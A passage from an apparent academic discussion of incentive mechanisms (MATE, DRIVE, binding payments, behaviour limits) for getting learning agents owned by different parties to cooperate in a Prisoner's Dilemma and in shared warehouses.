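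When two owners each choose the coefficient for their own agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can face another Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs. As shown earlier, an agent charged 1.5 for defecting earns nothing against an agent without the charge, which earns 4. If both owners use the charge, their agents earn 3 each, and if neither does, they earn 1 each.

MATE and DRIVE need no central planner, but they do not remove this problem. An owner can have its agent defect, ignore DRIVE's messages and keep the full 4 points. Altmann and colleagues expect agents that withhold messages to miss out on mutual benefits, but the exchange adds nothing between two cooperators. They also acknowledge that an agent could send false differences and cause others to be penalised unfairly. MATE rewards cooperators with extra tokens, but these matter only to an agent trained to value them, and an owner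 that cares only about the original payoffs can leave them out of training.

Binding payments between owners would avoid this weakness, because an owner could not escape them by changing how its agent learns. The owners would still have to agree on the amounts, and someone would have to enforce them.

A limit on behaviour is easier for outsiders to check than a coefficient. A warehouse operator can count collisions between robots from different companies without seeing how anyone trained them. But a limit on total collisions does not determine how many each company may cause, and each has a reason to claim as large a share as it can. It is unsettled whether the operator, a regulator or the companies themselves should divide the total.
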